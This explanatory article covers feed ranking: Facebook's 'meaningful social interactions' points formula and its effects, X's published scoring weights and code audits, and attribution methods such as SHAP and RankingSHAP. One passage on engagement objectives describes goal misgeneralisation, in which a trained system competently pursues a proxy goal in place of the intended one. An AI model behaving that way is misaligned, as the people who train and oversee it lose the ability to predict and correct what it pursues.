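The study compares whole timelines, so it can't separate the ranking model from retrieval, scoring weights and written rules. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and they rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling past them. The results cover a single short period. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on users' general hostility towards political opponents over periods of up to three months. The algorithm also influences the chronological timeline, because users often follow accounts that the ranked timeline has shown them.

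### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The most fully documented case of a company changing its proxy label is Facebook's. When Mosseri made his announcement in January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said he expected the time people spent on Facebook, and some measures of engagement, to fall. He presented this as acceptable for the sake of users' well-being.

Internal documents also point to a commercial motive. The Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), later entered into the record of a congressional hearing, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that employees feared people might eventually stop using the platform. The CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz), also based on internal documents, dates the plan for a new measure to December 2017.

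The measure, called meaningful social interactions (MSI), assigned points to actions. According to Hagey and Horwitz, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30 points. Multipliers then adjusted these points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers, ten significant comments earned as many points as 300 likes, whether the comments were congratulations or insults.

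In tests that Facebook ran in August 2018, people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Comments declined more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

Publishers and political parties noticed which posts were doing well. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the change was rewarding divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to produce them. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative because of the change. Facebook data scientists wrote in internal memos that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

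A component called "downstream MSI" ranked a post higher if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Facebook removed this component for civic and health content in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that reducing it limited the spread of false posts. Staff proposed going further. According to an internal memo about the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it lowered MSI much. Facebook had introduced MSI to represent meaningful contact, but had come to protect the number as a target in its own right.

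Facebook disputed the overall account. Its head of ranking, Lars Backstrom, told the reporters that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team working on the problem. Spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which in some cases had been growing for decades. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good, but he did not address the points formula.

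Readers can check some of this in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues), which includes many of the internal documents, among them one on the political parties' response and several on MSI. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a later plan to stop counting bullying and engagement bait towards MSI, which suggests that the original measure had counted them. But employees' posts are not settled company findings, and a former member of Facebook's integrity staff argues in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that outsiders easily misread them. According to the same article, emoji reactions had been worth five times a like since Facebook launched them, so that part of the formula was older than the 2018 change.

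The documents are good evidence of what Facebook measured and what its staff believed, but weaker evidence that the change caused the shift in content, because Peretti's company had lost traffic and the parties were describing their own motives. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) adds evidence from Facebook's engagement data that engagement with news and the political segregation of audiences rose around the time of the update, while the quality of the news fell.

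In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw uses the update as a natural experiment on US news between 2017 and 2019. He estimates that for every 1 percent increase in how much the network connected like-minded people, unreliable articles' lead in engagement over reliable ones grew by 0.41 percent. Users also became more likely to engage with news that matched their views when they saw it, even though their feeds contained slightly less of it. He attributes this to the greater prominence of friends' reshares, since people share partisan news more freely among those who agree with them.

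This differs from the explanation in the internal memos, which blamed the value placed on comments and reshares. One memo also found content from close connections more trustworthy. Shaw's estimates also depend on his model of how people share news. Both the studies and the documents report that less reliable news did better after the update, but they don't establish which part of the update was responsible.

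### Does the algorithm optimise for engagement?

People often say of cases like these that the algorithm optimises for engagement. This is a largely accurate description of how companies build feeds. They train prediction heads on engagement labels, sort posts by a weighted sum of the predictions, and tend to keep changes that raise engagement in live tests.

The loss usually rewards accuracy, though. Suppose a user scrolls past a post without liking it. With the pointwise loss, a head that predicted a 1 percent chance of a like has a loss of 0.01, and one that predicted 20 percent has a loss of 0.22. Gradient descent therefore favours the lower prediction. Engagement rises because people wrote a sorting rule that puts posts with high predictions first.

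Training a ranking model on engagement doesn't necessarily make engagement its goal. A system with that goal would give up a like today if that brought the user back tomorrow. A head trained to predict likes only calculates the probability of a like for each candidate post, so it would not raise a post's score because the post might bring the user back. It is harder to tell whether recommenders trained to maximise engagement over many visits have this goal.

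A trained model might learn something other than what its training rewarded. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers systems that learn to act from rewards. Sometimes a proxy goal leads to much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour in use, and the system then behaves as if it were pursuing the proxy. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes it from ordinary incompetence on new inputs, because the system still acts competently but towards the wrong goal.

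The experiments so far have used game-like environments. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the failure in agents trained on Procgen, a set of varied, automatically generated environments, when the researchers changed those environments slightly. More varied training data reduced the problem. Ranking models that only score candidates are a different kind of system, but their behaviour can depart from the stated objective in a similar way. The toy model with parameters (0, 1) predicts engagement well as long as popular posts come from authors the user likes. If someone uses fake accounts to inflate a post's views, the model will rank that post first even if no real user wants it. Someone who knew only that the model was "optimising for engagement" would predict the wrong ranking.

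There are still good reasons to use the everyday phrase. Narayanan acknowledges that platforms have other goals and that engagement may be a small part of the code, but argues that it is the core logic and a useful way to understand how posts spread. The phrase helps explain why clickbait flourished when YouTube counted clicks, without making any claim about what happens inside the model. It also draws attention to a decision that people made and could change.

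Describing a ranking model's objective as "engagement" is imprecise because the word covers actions that can move in opposite directions. After Facebook's 2018 ranking change, for example, time spent on Facebook fell while the company was prioritising its measure of interaction. A company could instead state which actions its model predicts, how it combines the predictions, and which metric it uses to decide whether to keep a change.

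## What published scoring weights and source code reveal

In March 2023 Twitter released much of its recommendation code, along with the formula and weights that combine its model's predictions into a score. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, calls this the first time a major social media platform had published such a formula. Elon Musk, the company's owner, promised that anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users", in a post quoted in Bekavac and Mayer's (2026) audit of the code. The company, now called X, published more code in 2025 and 2026, so outsiders can check how close each release comes to that promise.

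### The 2023 scoring weights

The main code did not contain the scoring weights. Twitter adjusted them often and stored them separately, so it had to publish them in the documentation of a second repository, the one for machine learning. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* transcribes the values, including these:

| Predicted action | Scoring weight |
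|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| "Good click" (two versions) | 11 and 10 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the tweet's author then engages with | 75 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested in this tweet" | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

A reply has 27 times the scoring weight of a like, and a reply that the post's author engages with has 150 times. Bekavac and Mayer give the same ratios.

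Some news coverage got the ratios badly wrong. Social Media Today reproduced a list from April 2023 that put likes at 30x, retweets at 20x and replies at 1x, which places replies last instead of far ahead. The list may describe another part of the system, such as the "light ranker", a simpler model that Twitter's search index used to rank tweets. In *Twitter Algorithm Review*, pashanomics warned that the light ranker might weight likes and replies in a different ratio from the main model.

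The same article also confused the two things that engineers call weights. Twitter had said it would not release "model weights", meaning the learned parameters. The article reported that outside coders had nevertheless found "the weighting data", but they had found a set of multipliers, and the learned parameters were still secret.

A later Social Media Today article presented the 2023 values as current and described them as "out of 100". They are not on a 100-point scale, since the weight for a report is −369. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying every weight by 10 would leave the order of the weighted sums unchanged.

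### Why the largest scoring weight may not matter most

Each scoring weight multiplies the predicted probability of an action, so an action with a large weight can still have little effect on a post's score if its probability is low. The next table scores two posts using invented probabilities.

| Post | Likes | Replies | Reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.027 | 0 | 0.077 |
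| B | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.27 | 0.0005 × −369 = −0.1845 | 0.0955 |
| B, with a slightly higher chance of a report | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.0006 × −369 = −0.2214 | 0.0586 |

B ranks above A at first, but it drops below A if the model's estimate of B's chance of being reported rises from 5 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. By Shamir and Lin's measure, those two estimates differ by 18 percent, about the average difference they found between Google's duplicate models.

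Likes supply about 65 percent of A's score, even though a like has the smallest scoring weight in Twitter's list above. A large contribution to the score doesn't guarantee an effect on the order. If the model gave every candidate a 2 percent chance of a reply, replies would add 0.27 to every score without changing the order. To find out which action most affects the order of a feed, a researcher needs the model's predictions for real candidates and has to measure how much they vary between candidates.

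The scoring weights support narrower claims. In 2023, each extra percentage point of predicted reply probability added 0.135 to a tweet's score if the other predictions stayed the same. Narayanan also suggested that users could improve their feeds by spending some time marking tweets they didn't want, because negative feedback had a large scoring weight.

Outsiders could not answer most other questions because Twitter withheld the trained models and the data, which Narayanan attributes to users' privacy. Twitter published code for training the models and suggested using simulated data. But Narayanan points out that a model's behaviour depends more on its data than on its training algorithm, so a model trained on simulated data would reveal little about what spreads on Twitter. For most kinds of rule violation, Twitter also withheld the training code for its detection classifiers, because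 it feared that people would use the code to evade detection. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* described the release as highly redacted and incomplete.

### Tracing a post backwards through the code

X's next large release came in September 2025. According to X, it covers the For You timeline and recommended notifications, but it lacks the top-level build files outsiders would need to compile everything together.

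The source code is hard to read because the repository contains about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, cite a review of 176 studies that audited algorithms. Only one had inspected source code, and that code was not for a recommender.

Their method, the backwards walk, first uses X's public statements, but only to list the components worth inspecting. They then start at the code that assembles the finished timeline and trace each decision back to whatever produced it. They also check reachability, meaning whether the product uses a piece of code, and set aside any code it doesn't use. Each trail ends either inside the repository or at something X did not release, which they call a dead-end. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references between files, then checked every claim about the code themselves against one fixed version of it.

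They sort each component into one of four classes:

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and the values it uses | The rule that removes posts older than 48 hours |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses in production | The multiplier for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow (0.75 by default) |
| Interface only | A request to an outside service and the kind of answer it returns | The main ranking model |
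| Opaque | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

To show how these classes combine, Bekavac and Mayer trace how a reply by a user with a paid blue checkmark is scored for a viewer who doesn't follow that user. About 35 sources can supply posts from accounts a viewer doesn't follow, and settings outside the code determine which of them run. Visible rules check the reply's age and whether the viewer has already seen it. Outside services then supply the author's verification status, a score for how well the reply matches the viewer's interests, and sometimes labels from Grok, X's large language model.

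The main ranking model, also an outside service, predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the code adds up the predictions using weights that the release doesn't include. By default, the code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 56.25 percent of the original score. If X has turned on the Grok filters, they can remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the code inserts advertisements and other modules at fixed positions.

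An auditor can therefore describe the route the reply takes but cannot calculate its score or say where it will land.

### Thirteen dead-ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in the code that the product uses. Four concern models and their signals: the main ranking model, an alternative called Phoenix, the interest-similarity scores and the calculation of users' reputation scores. Another three concern Grok. X did not release the system that produces Grok's labels or the labels' definitions, and it redacted the identifiers of Grok's topic categories.

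X also did not release whatever fills the table of evergreen posts and the index of evergreen videos, the source of the verification flags other than the blue one, or the video product behind a carousel in the feed. The release also lacks the values of the ranking model's 30 scoring weights and the switch settings that turn several components on or off.

All 30 scoring weights default to 0.0, which would make the weighted sum 0 for every post, whatever the model predicted. The permitted range for the reports weight includes only zero and negative values, but 22 of the 30 weights can take any value between −10,000 and 10,000, so readers can't tell from the code whether X rewards or penalises those actions. X can also use different weights for different groups of users in an experiment, so there may be no single set to publish.

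The Grok labels are harder to audit than the classifiers that Twitter published in 2023, which at least had a visible architecture. The code contains labels for "spam" and "slop" but defines neither, so nobody can check from the release whether Grok applies them evenly to different groups of speakers. A language model may also label the same post differently on a second run. Because X generates the labels once per post and stores them, an auditor would need the stored labels as well as the model and its prompts.

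Bekavac and Mayer accept that X has reasons to withhold some information from its release. Competitors could copy the ranking logic, and spammers could use detailed moderation rules to avoid detection. But outsiders can't tell from the release which omissions these reasons justify.

### From a written boost to a model input

The treatment of paying users shows how a system can become harder to describe even as its owner publishes more code. In March 2023 the code multiplied the scores of tweets by Twitter Blue subscribers by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. These multipliers were in the code but not in the list of scoring weights, and Landian News remarked that the list gave no weight for verified users. By July 2023 the code also boosted creators eligible to sell subscriptions, with multipliers of 1.1 and 1.3.

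Even these explicit multipliers weren't enough to work out how many more people saw the tweets. Suppose a subscriber's tweet scores 0.03 and the multiplier raises it to 0.12. If the other candidates score between 0.04 and 0.10, the tweet moves from last place to first. If the other candidates all come from subscribers whom the viewer also follows, they get the same multiplier and the order doesn't change. Narayanan warns that the gain in reach could be less than twofold or more than fourfold, since users' reactions affect later rankings. Only Twitter could have measured the gain, by running an experiment.

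In the 2025 release, the multipliers are gone or sit in code that the product no longer uses. The ranking model instead receives the author's blue-checkmark status as a feature. The model may have learned to raise these authors' scores, to lower them, to do either depending on the viewer and the post, or to ignore the feature almost entirely. The code therefore doesn't show whether X still boosts paying users in the For You feed. It gives more evidence about notifications, because the notification code still calls an older service that by default puts posts by authors with the blue checkmark first.

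X could test its ranking model by scoring matched posts with the verification feature switched on and off, as Bekavac and Mayer suggest. This would measure the feature's direct effect on the model's scores, but measuring its effect on reach would still require an experiment with users.

### Code that exists and code that acts

Some of the released code has no effect on the feed. The 2025 update rebuilt the For You product around a new pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023 in place. Their files refer to 36 settings that the 2025 release doesn't define. These include 17 old scoring weights and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. The repository's July 2023 version defines all 36, so they aren't secret, and the new product never runs the code that uses them. Bekavac and Mayer say that if they hadn't checked which code the new product reaches, they would have reported mechanisms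 that X no longer runs.

Code can also run without affecting the ranking. One Grok label records a post's political inclination as left, right, neutral or another value. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for metrics, and it doesn't affect recommendations. This is consistent with the released code, where no filter, multiplier or model input uses the label. However, a logging option that is off by default can record how many left, right and neutral posts the system served to each user. Bekavac and Mayer can't tell whether X has turned the option on or whether unreleased services use the counts.

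The reachability check follows the pipelines registered in the release, which may differ from those X deploys, and it cannot show how often any mechanism acts. The public repository has had only two substantive updates since its first release, although Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours.

To close the gaps, Bekavac and Mayer ask for the production values of the scoring weights and switches. For Grok, they want the prompts, the training objectives and a measure of accuracy for each type of label. They also ask X to mark which code its products use and to update the public version in step with production. Vetted researchers may be able to request some of this information under the EU's Digital Services Act.

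### The Grok-based repository

In January 2026, before anyone had filled these gaps, X published a separate repository for a rewritten system. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it because they had already begun their work and X's help pages still referred to the older one.

The new ranking model, also called Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. X adapted it from the published code of Grok-1. The model takes a user's history of likes, replies and other actions, and predicts how she will respond to each candidate. The system then combines the predictions in a weighted sum, as before.

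heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported that this first version contained neither the scoring weights, nor Phoenix's learned parameters, nor its training data. Readers could see that a block counts against a post and a reply counts for it, but not by how much. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubted that a partial release would bring clarity, in part because Grok's role in the feed was unclear.

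According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Musk had promised a new release every four weeks with notes on what had changed. X's update notes, published with the code, are dated May 15, almost four months after the first release on January 20. The May version added a small Phoenix model with its learned parameters, so outsiders can run it without training their own. The model has two transformer layers and uses embeddings of 256 numbers.

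For the first time, a researcher could change one post in an invented user's history and see how a Phoenix model's predictions moved. The results would describe the small model, though. X's production model could respond differently, and X's notes do not compare the two.

X also claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". The same document explains that X no longer designs features by hand to judge a post's relevance, and that the transformer learns this from users' actions. In that sense the claim may be true of Phoenix's inputs, but it doesn't mean that people have stopped writing ranking rules.

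The document lists ten filters that remove posts before scoring, including old posts, posts with muted keywords and posts the user has already seen. Two more filters act after the ranking. One rule lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. According to the *X Algorithm Playbook*, the code counts a predicted video view only if the video exceeds a minimum length. People set these rules and also choose the scoring weights.

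The code shows that Phoenix's predictions for a post don't depend on which other posts it scores at the same time, because the model cannot compare candidates with each other. The post's final score can still depend on those other posts, because the rule about repeated authors takes them into account.

### The August 2026 release

On August 13, 2026, X added much of what had been missing. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the codebase grew to 10 to 15 times its previous size and now includes the parameters that weigh different signals. The most detailed account is JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author examined the repository with the help of AI. It is a weaker source than a checked audit, so its figures are best treated as one person's reading of the code.

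JOPR counts about sixty predictions per post and gives these scoring weights, among others:

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

With the August values, post A from the earlier example would score 0.06 and post B would score −0.007, so A would now rank first even though B has a lower chance of being reported. The example leaves out most of the predictions, and Phoenix would make its own. Still, the example shows that an explanation based on the 2023 list could be wrong for 2026.

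X's scoring weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post. The formula does not count the likes and reports the post has already received. Soon after the new figures appeared, people divided 234 by 0.5 and began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. A long comment in X's code now explains the mistake and adds that rare actions need larger scoring weights to have any effect. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), whose title means "Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like", invites the same misunderstanding.

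JOPR notes that an organised campaign of reports could still affect a post through moderation, or through the data X uses to train its models.

According to JOPR, five adjustments follow the weighted sum. If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, the code moves its score into a narrow band just above zero, below the scores of all other posts. This also avoids multiplying negative scores by fractions, which would raise them (−1 times 0.75 is −0.75). The code may then lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth or sixteenth position.

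Next comes the rule on repeated authors. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent, the third 43.75 percent and the fourth about 34 percent, with a minimum of 25 percent. These figures fit a short formula, where $k$ is the number of posts by the same author that come before:

$$\text{multiplier} = 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5^k$$

The code applies a further multiplier of 0.75 to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow and to replies and reposts from accounts she does follow. It then rearranges the selection to avoid posts that are too similar. The system may move ordinary posts again so that advertisements appear only next to suitable ones.

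One documented rule raises the scoring weight for replies from 5 to 20 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is original. This adds 0.30 to the score if the model predicts a 2 percent chance of a reply, but only 0.015 if it predicts a 0.1 percent chance. The rule mainly helps posts by friends that the viewer is likely to reply to, so "X boosts posts by friends" would be a poor summary.

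The visibility rules can be described just as exactly. JOPR found that X applies 26 fewer checks to a post when the viewer follows its author, so the system can hide a post from non-followers while showing it to followers. A user who asks whether X is suppressing her posts may need a different answer for each group.

This release supplied an equivalent of the scoring weights, one of the things Bekavac and Mayer had requested for the older repository. But according to Business Standard, X still withholds the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, to stop people from using the information to avoid them. JOPR also found several features that are included but off by default, including an alternative way of scoring posts. The default settings don't show which features X has switched on for a particular user.

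### Whether X runs the code it published

Messing saw nothing in 2023 to suggest that the published code was inauthentic, though this does not confirm that it was authentic. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it discloses. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised in July 2026 to publish X's whole codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it.

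Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch in an interview quoted by Slashdot that the August release lets outsiders run "the ranker and the score" themselves. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers with early access trained and ran Phoenix independently. This is good evidence that the code works. But training produces new learned parameters, so the researchers' model may not rank posts the way X's does.

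To check the public code directly, reviewers would run it on a sample of real requests from X's logs, with the learned parameters and settings X was using at the time, and compare the results with the feeds users received. They would have to repeat the check after major updates.

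## Attributing a ranking to its inputs

Anyone who can run a ranking model can change its inputs and see how the order changes. Feature attribution summarizes many such experiments by assigning each input feature a share of responsibility for an output. An engineer might report, for example, that a page's text mattered more to its position than its clicks did. The shares depend on how the engineer removes a feature and what they measure afterwards.

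A search engine with invented numbers shows how much these choices matter. It scores each document by multiplying a text-match value by a click value:

| Document | Text | Clicks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 4 |

### Explaining one score

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model around a single prediction. It makes many altered copies of the input and has the original model score each one. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to those scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the input, and uses the coefficients of that sum as the explanation.

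Near document A, the fitted sum rises by 3 for each unit of text and by 5 for each unit of clicks, because the model multiplies the two features. Near document C, the coefficients are 4 for text and 1 for clicks. Each explanation is correct near its own document but fails further away. For example, doubling both of A's values raises its score to 60, but the sum fitted near A predicts 45. LIME users therefore have to decide how much the altered copies may differ from the original.

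SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), instead uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features, and a coalition $S$ is any group of them. The value $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the features in $S$. With $n$ features, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

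where $N$ is the set of all features. This is the average change in output when feature $i$ joins, taken over every order in which the features could join.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP substitutes a baseline value. If the baseline is 1 for both features, document A scores 1 with neither of its own values, 5 with only its text, 3 with only its clicks and 15 with both. Text adds 4 if it is included first and 12 if it is included second, so its share is the average, 8. Clicks add 2 or 10, so their share is 6. The shares add up to 14, the difference between A's score and the baseline score.

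### Why this doesn't explain the order

These shares correctly attribute more of A's score to text than to clicks, but they give the wrong impression of why A came first. A's text match is worse than B's, and A ranks above B only because of its clicks.

Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, demonstrate the same problem with a hiring model whose rules they wrote themselves. The model adds up a candidate's skills, experience and grade, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and usually multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate doesn't meet the job's minimum requirements. In one test, all three candidates met the requirements and scored 2.37, 2.18 and 1.67. If none had met them, the scores would have been 0.237, 0.218 and 0.167, and the ranking would have been the same. SHAP, applied to the individual scores, still rated meeting the requirements as the most important feature.

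### RankingSHAP

The method that Heuss and colleagues propose divides up a number that describes the whole order. It works as follows:

1. Choose a coalition of features to keep, and draw a background example, such as a random document from the training data.
2. In every candidate, replace the other features with the background example's values.
3. Have the model rank the altered candidates.
4. Compare the new order with the original using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs.
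5. Repeat with other coalitions and background examples, and pass the results to standard SHAP software, which estimates each feature's share.

All candidates get the same replacement values, so a hidden feature no longer distinguishes them. The next table applies the first four steps to the search engine, with a baseline of 1 for both features. Its last column is for a second method, described below.

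| Features kept | Scores of A, B and C | Order | Kendall's tau | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | All tied | 0 | 0.854 |
| Text | 5, 6, 1 | B, A, C | 1/3 | 0.840 |
| Clicks | 3, 1, 4 | C, A, B | −1/3 | 0.792 |
| Both | 15, 6, 4 | A, B, C | 1 | 1 |

Adding text first raises tau from 0 to 1/3. Adding it second raises tau from −1/3 to 1, a gain of 4/3. Text's share is the average of these gains, 5/6. Adding clicks first lowers tau by 1/3, and adding them second raises it by 2/3, so their share is 1/6. Clicks alone produce a mostly reversed order, but their share is positive because the model does not put A above B without them.

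Besides Kendall's tau, Heuss and colleagues suggest measuring changes in the top few results, in one document's position, or in how two groups of documents rank against each other. A feature could matter a lot for one of these measures and hardly at all for another.

### RankSHAP

In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) use the same Shapley formula but measure each ordering by NDCG, which emphasises the top of the list. NDCG requires a relevance value for every document. Where human judgements are missing, they use the ranking model's own scores, and they suggest clicks or a simple word-matching formula as alternatives.

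Their experiments explain text rankers, so the features are words. To leave a word out, they delete it from the query and every document, rerun the ranker and compute the NDCG of the new order. They do this for up to 5,000 coalitions per ranking. As in LIME, they then fit a linear model to the results, but they weight the coalitions so that the model's coefficients approximate Shapley values.

The last column of the table uses the search engine's scores as relevance values and averages over all possible orders when the documents tie. Text gets a share of 0.097 and clicks get 0.049, so text accounts for 67 percent of the total, compared with 83 percent under Kendall's tau, although the model, documents and baseline are the same.

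Chowdhury and colleagues place two conditions on the measure. It must not fall when a document becomes more relevant, and it must not fall when a more relevant document swaps places with a less relevant one above it. They also adapt four axioms from game theory:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Rank-efficiency | The shares add up to the difference between the value with all features and the value with none |
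| Rank-missingness | A feature that never changes the value gets a share of 0 |
| Rank-symmetry | Two features that always have the same effect get equal shares |
| Rank-monotonicity | If a feature adds at least as much in one model as in another, for every coalition, its share in the first model is at least as large |

A classic theorem shows that only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Chowdhury and colleagues claim that RankingSHAP satisfies none of them, while Heuss and colleagues say that it inherits SHAP's axioms. In the search example, both sets of shares add up to the correct totals, 1 for tau and 0.146 for NDCG.

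The criticism relies on a formula that compares the model's ranking with a simpler stand-in model's. The algorithm that Heuss and colleagues published instead compares the model's altered ranking with its original one. That algorithm satisfies the axioms with respect to tau, apart from errors in estimating the shares. The axioms determine how to divide a number among the features, but not whether that number should be tau or NDCG.

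### Baselines and the cost of computation

If the baseline were 0 instead of 1, hiding either feature would reduce every score to 0, and all the documents would tie. Text and clicks would therefore each get a share of 1/2. The baseline matters because the model multiplies its features. If the model added them, changing the baseline would shift every document's score by the same amount and leave the order unchanged.

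The shares also depend on how the software orders tied documents. Suppose it leaves them in their stored order, which happens to be A, B, C. Hiding both features then reproduces the original ranking, with a tau of 1, and the shares become 1/3 for text and −1/3 for clicks. A reader who didn't know this rule could conclude that clicks had worked against the ranking.

In practice, researchers average over many background examples. Heuss and colleagues drew 100 for their smaller dataset but only 20 for the larger one, to limit computing time. Researchers still have to choose which examples to draw from. Chowdhury and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Fernando and others in which different reference values for the same query produced attributions with little correlation.

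The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. The smaller dataset has 46 features, so an exact calculation by brute force would need about 70 trillion rankings for one query and one background example. Heuss and colleagues instead estimated their reference values from 65,536 samples.

Simple formulas sometimes have faster exact methods. In *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld (2026) study how much the weight on each column of a table contributes to the order of its rows. They assume that the alternative values for each weight are independent of those for the other weights. The same question applies to the scoring weights of a feed.

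If rows are sorted by the first column, with later columns breaking ties, exact calculation for Kendall's tau is fast even with many columns. If they are sorted by a weighted sum, as feeds usually are, the problem is #P-hard with numbers in their usual binary form, so a fast, exact general method is very unlikely. Exact calculation is still practical if the number of columns is small and fixed, and random sampling gives a good approximation in every case studied.

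### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. For example, document B would have come first if its click value had been above 2.5, or if its text value had been above 15. This gives B's publisher a target, which an attribution doesn't. It also shows that B may be able to reach first place more easily through clicks than through text, even though text has the larger share in every version of the attribution above except the one with a baseline of 0.

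A ranking usually has many possible counterfactuals, so someone has to choose which to report. People often report the smallest change, but comparing 1.5 units of clicks with 9 units of text requires a shared scale. The smallest change may also be one that nobody can make, such as an earlier publication date.

A counterfactual can provide clear evidence of bias. Heuss and colleagues' hiring model multiplies the scores of graduates of one university by 0.7. In one list, a graduate of that university has the best record, worth 2.27 points, but the penalty lowers her score to 1.59 and puts her third. Changing only the name of her university would put her first. Bekavac and Mayer propose a similar test for X, which would change only the blue checkmark across many posts.

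Such a test holds everything else constant, but in practice other things rarely stay the same. A publisher who attracts more clicks may also attract more links, while competitors improve their own pages and the company retrains its model. A counterfactual therefore describes the current model's calculation and is a less reliable guide to what will happen if someone acts on it.

### Testing an attribution against known rules

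Researchers who write a model's rules themselves can check directly whether an attribution is faithful. Heuss and colleagues tested their hiring model on five lists of three or four candidates. Before comparing attribution methods, they worked out roughly how important certain features should be in each list.

RankingSHAP met these expectations in all five lists. SHAP applied to individual scores met them in only two, as did a simpler method that selects the two most useful features. One list included an unqualified graduate of a favoured university, to whom the model did not apply the minimum requirements. All three methods detected the university's influence in that list. Only RankingSHAP detected the penalty against the other university.

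RankingSHAP also gave the university a larger share in a list of candidates from several countries. The university was relevant there because it is needed to interpret grades on different scales. An attribution can therefore show that the university mattered without showing whether its influence was fair. Heuss and colleagues recommend comparing attributions across queries, then looking at the candidates for any query with unusual attributions.

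### Testing an attribution on a trained model

A trained model has no written rules to check an attribution against, so researchers test whether the attribution predicts the model's behaviour. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) describes two common tests. The insertion test starts with every feature hidden and reveals them from most to least important. If the attribution is good, the output should quickly return to its original value. The paper's deletion test removes the least important features first, which should change the output as little as possible. Other versions remove the most important features first and look for a large change.

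For the search engine, revealing text first gives tau values of 1/3 and then 1, while revealing clicks first gives −1/3 and then 1. The insertion test therefore also indicates that text is more important. With a baseline of 0, both sequences are 0 and then 1, so the test can't distinguish the two features. The test result, like the attribution, therefore depends on the baseline.

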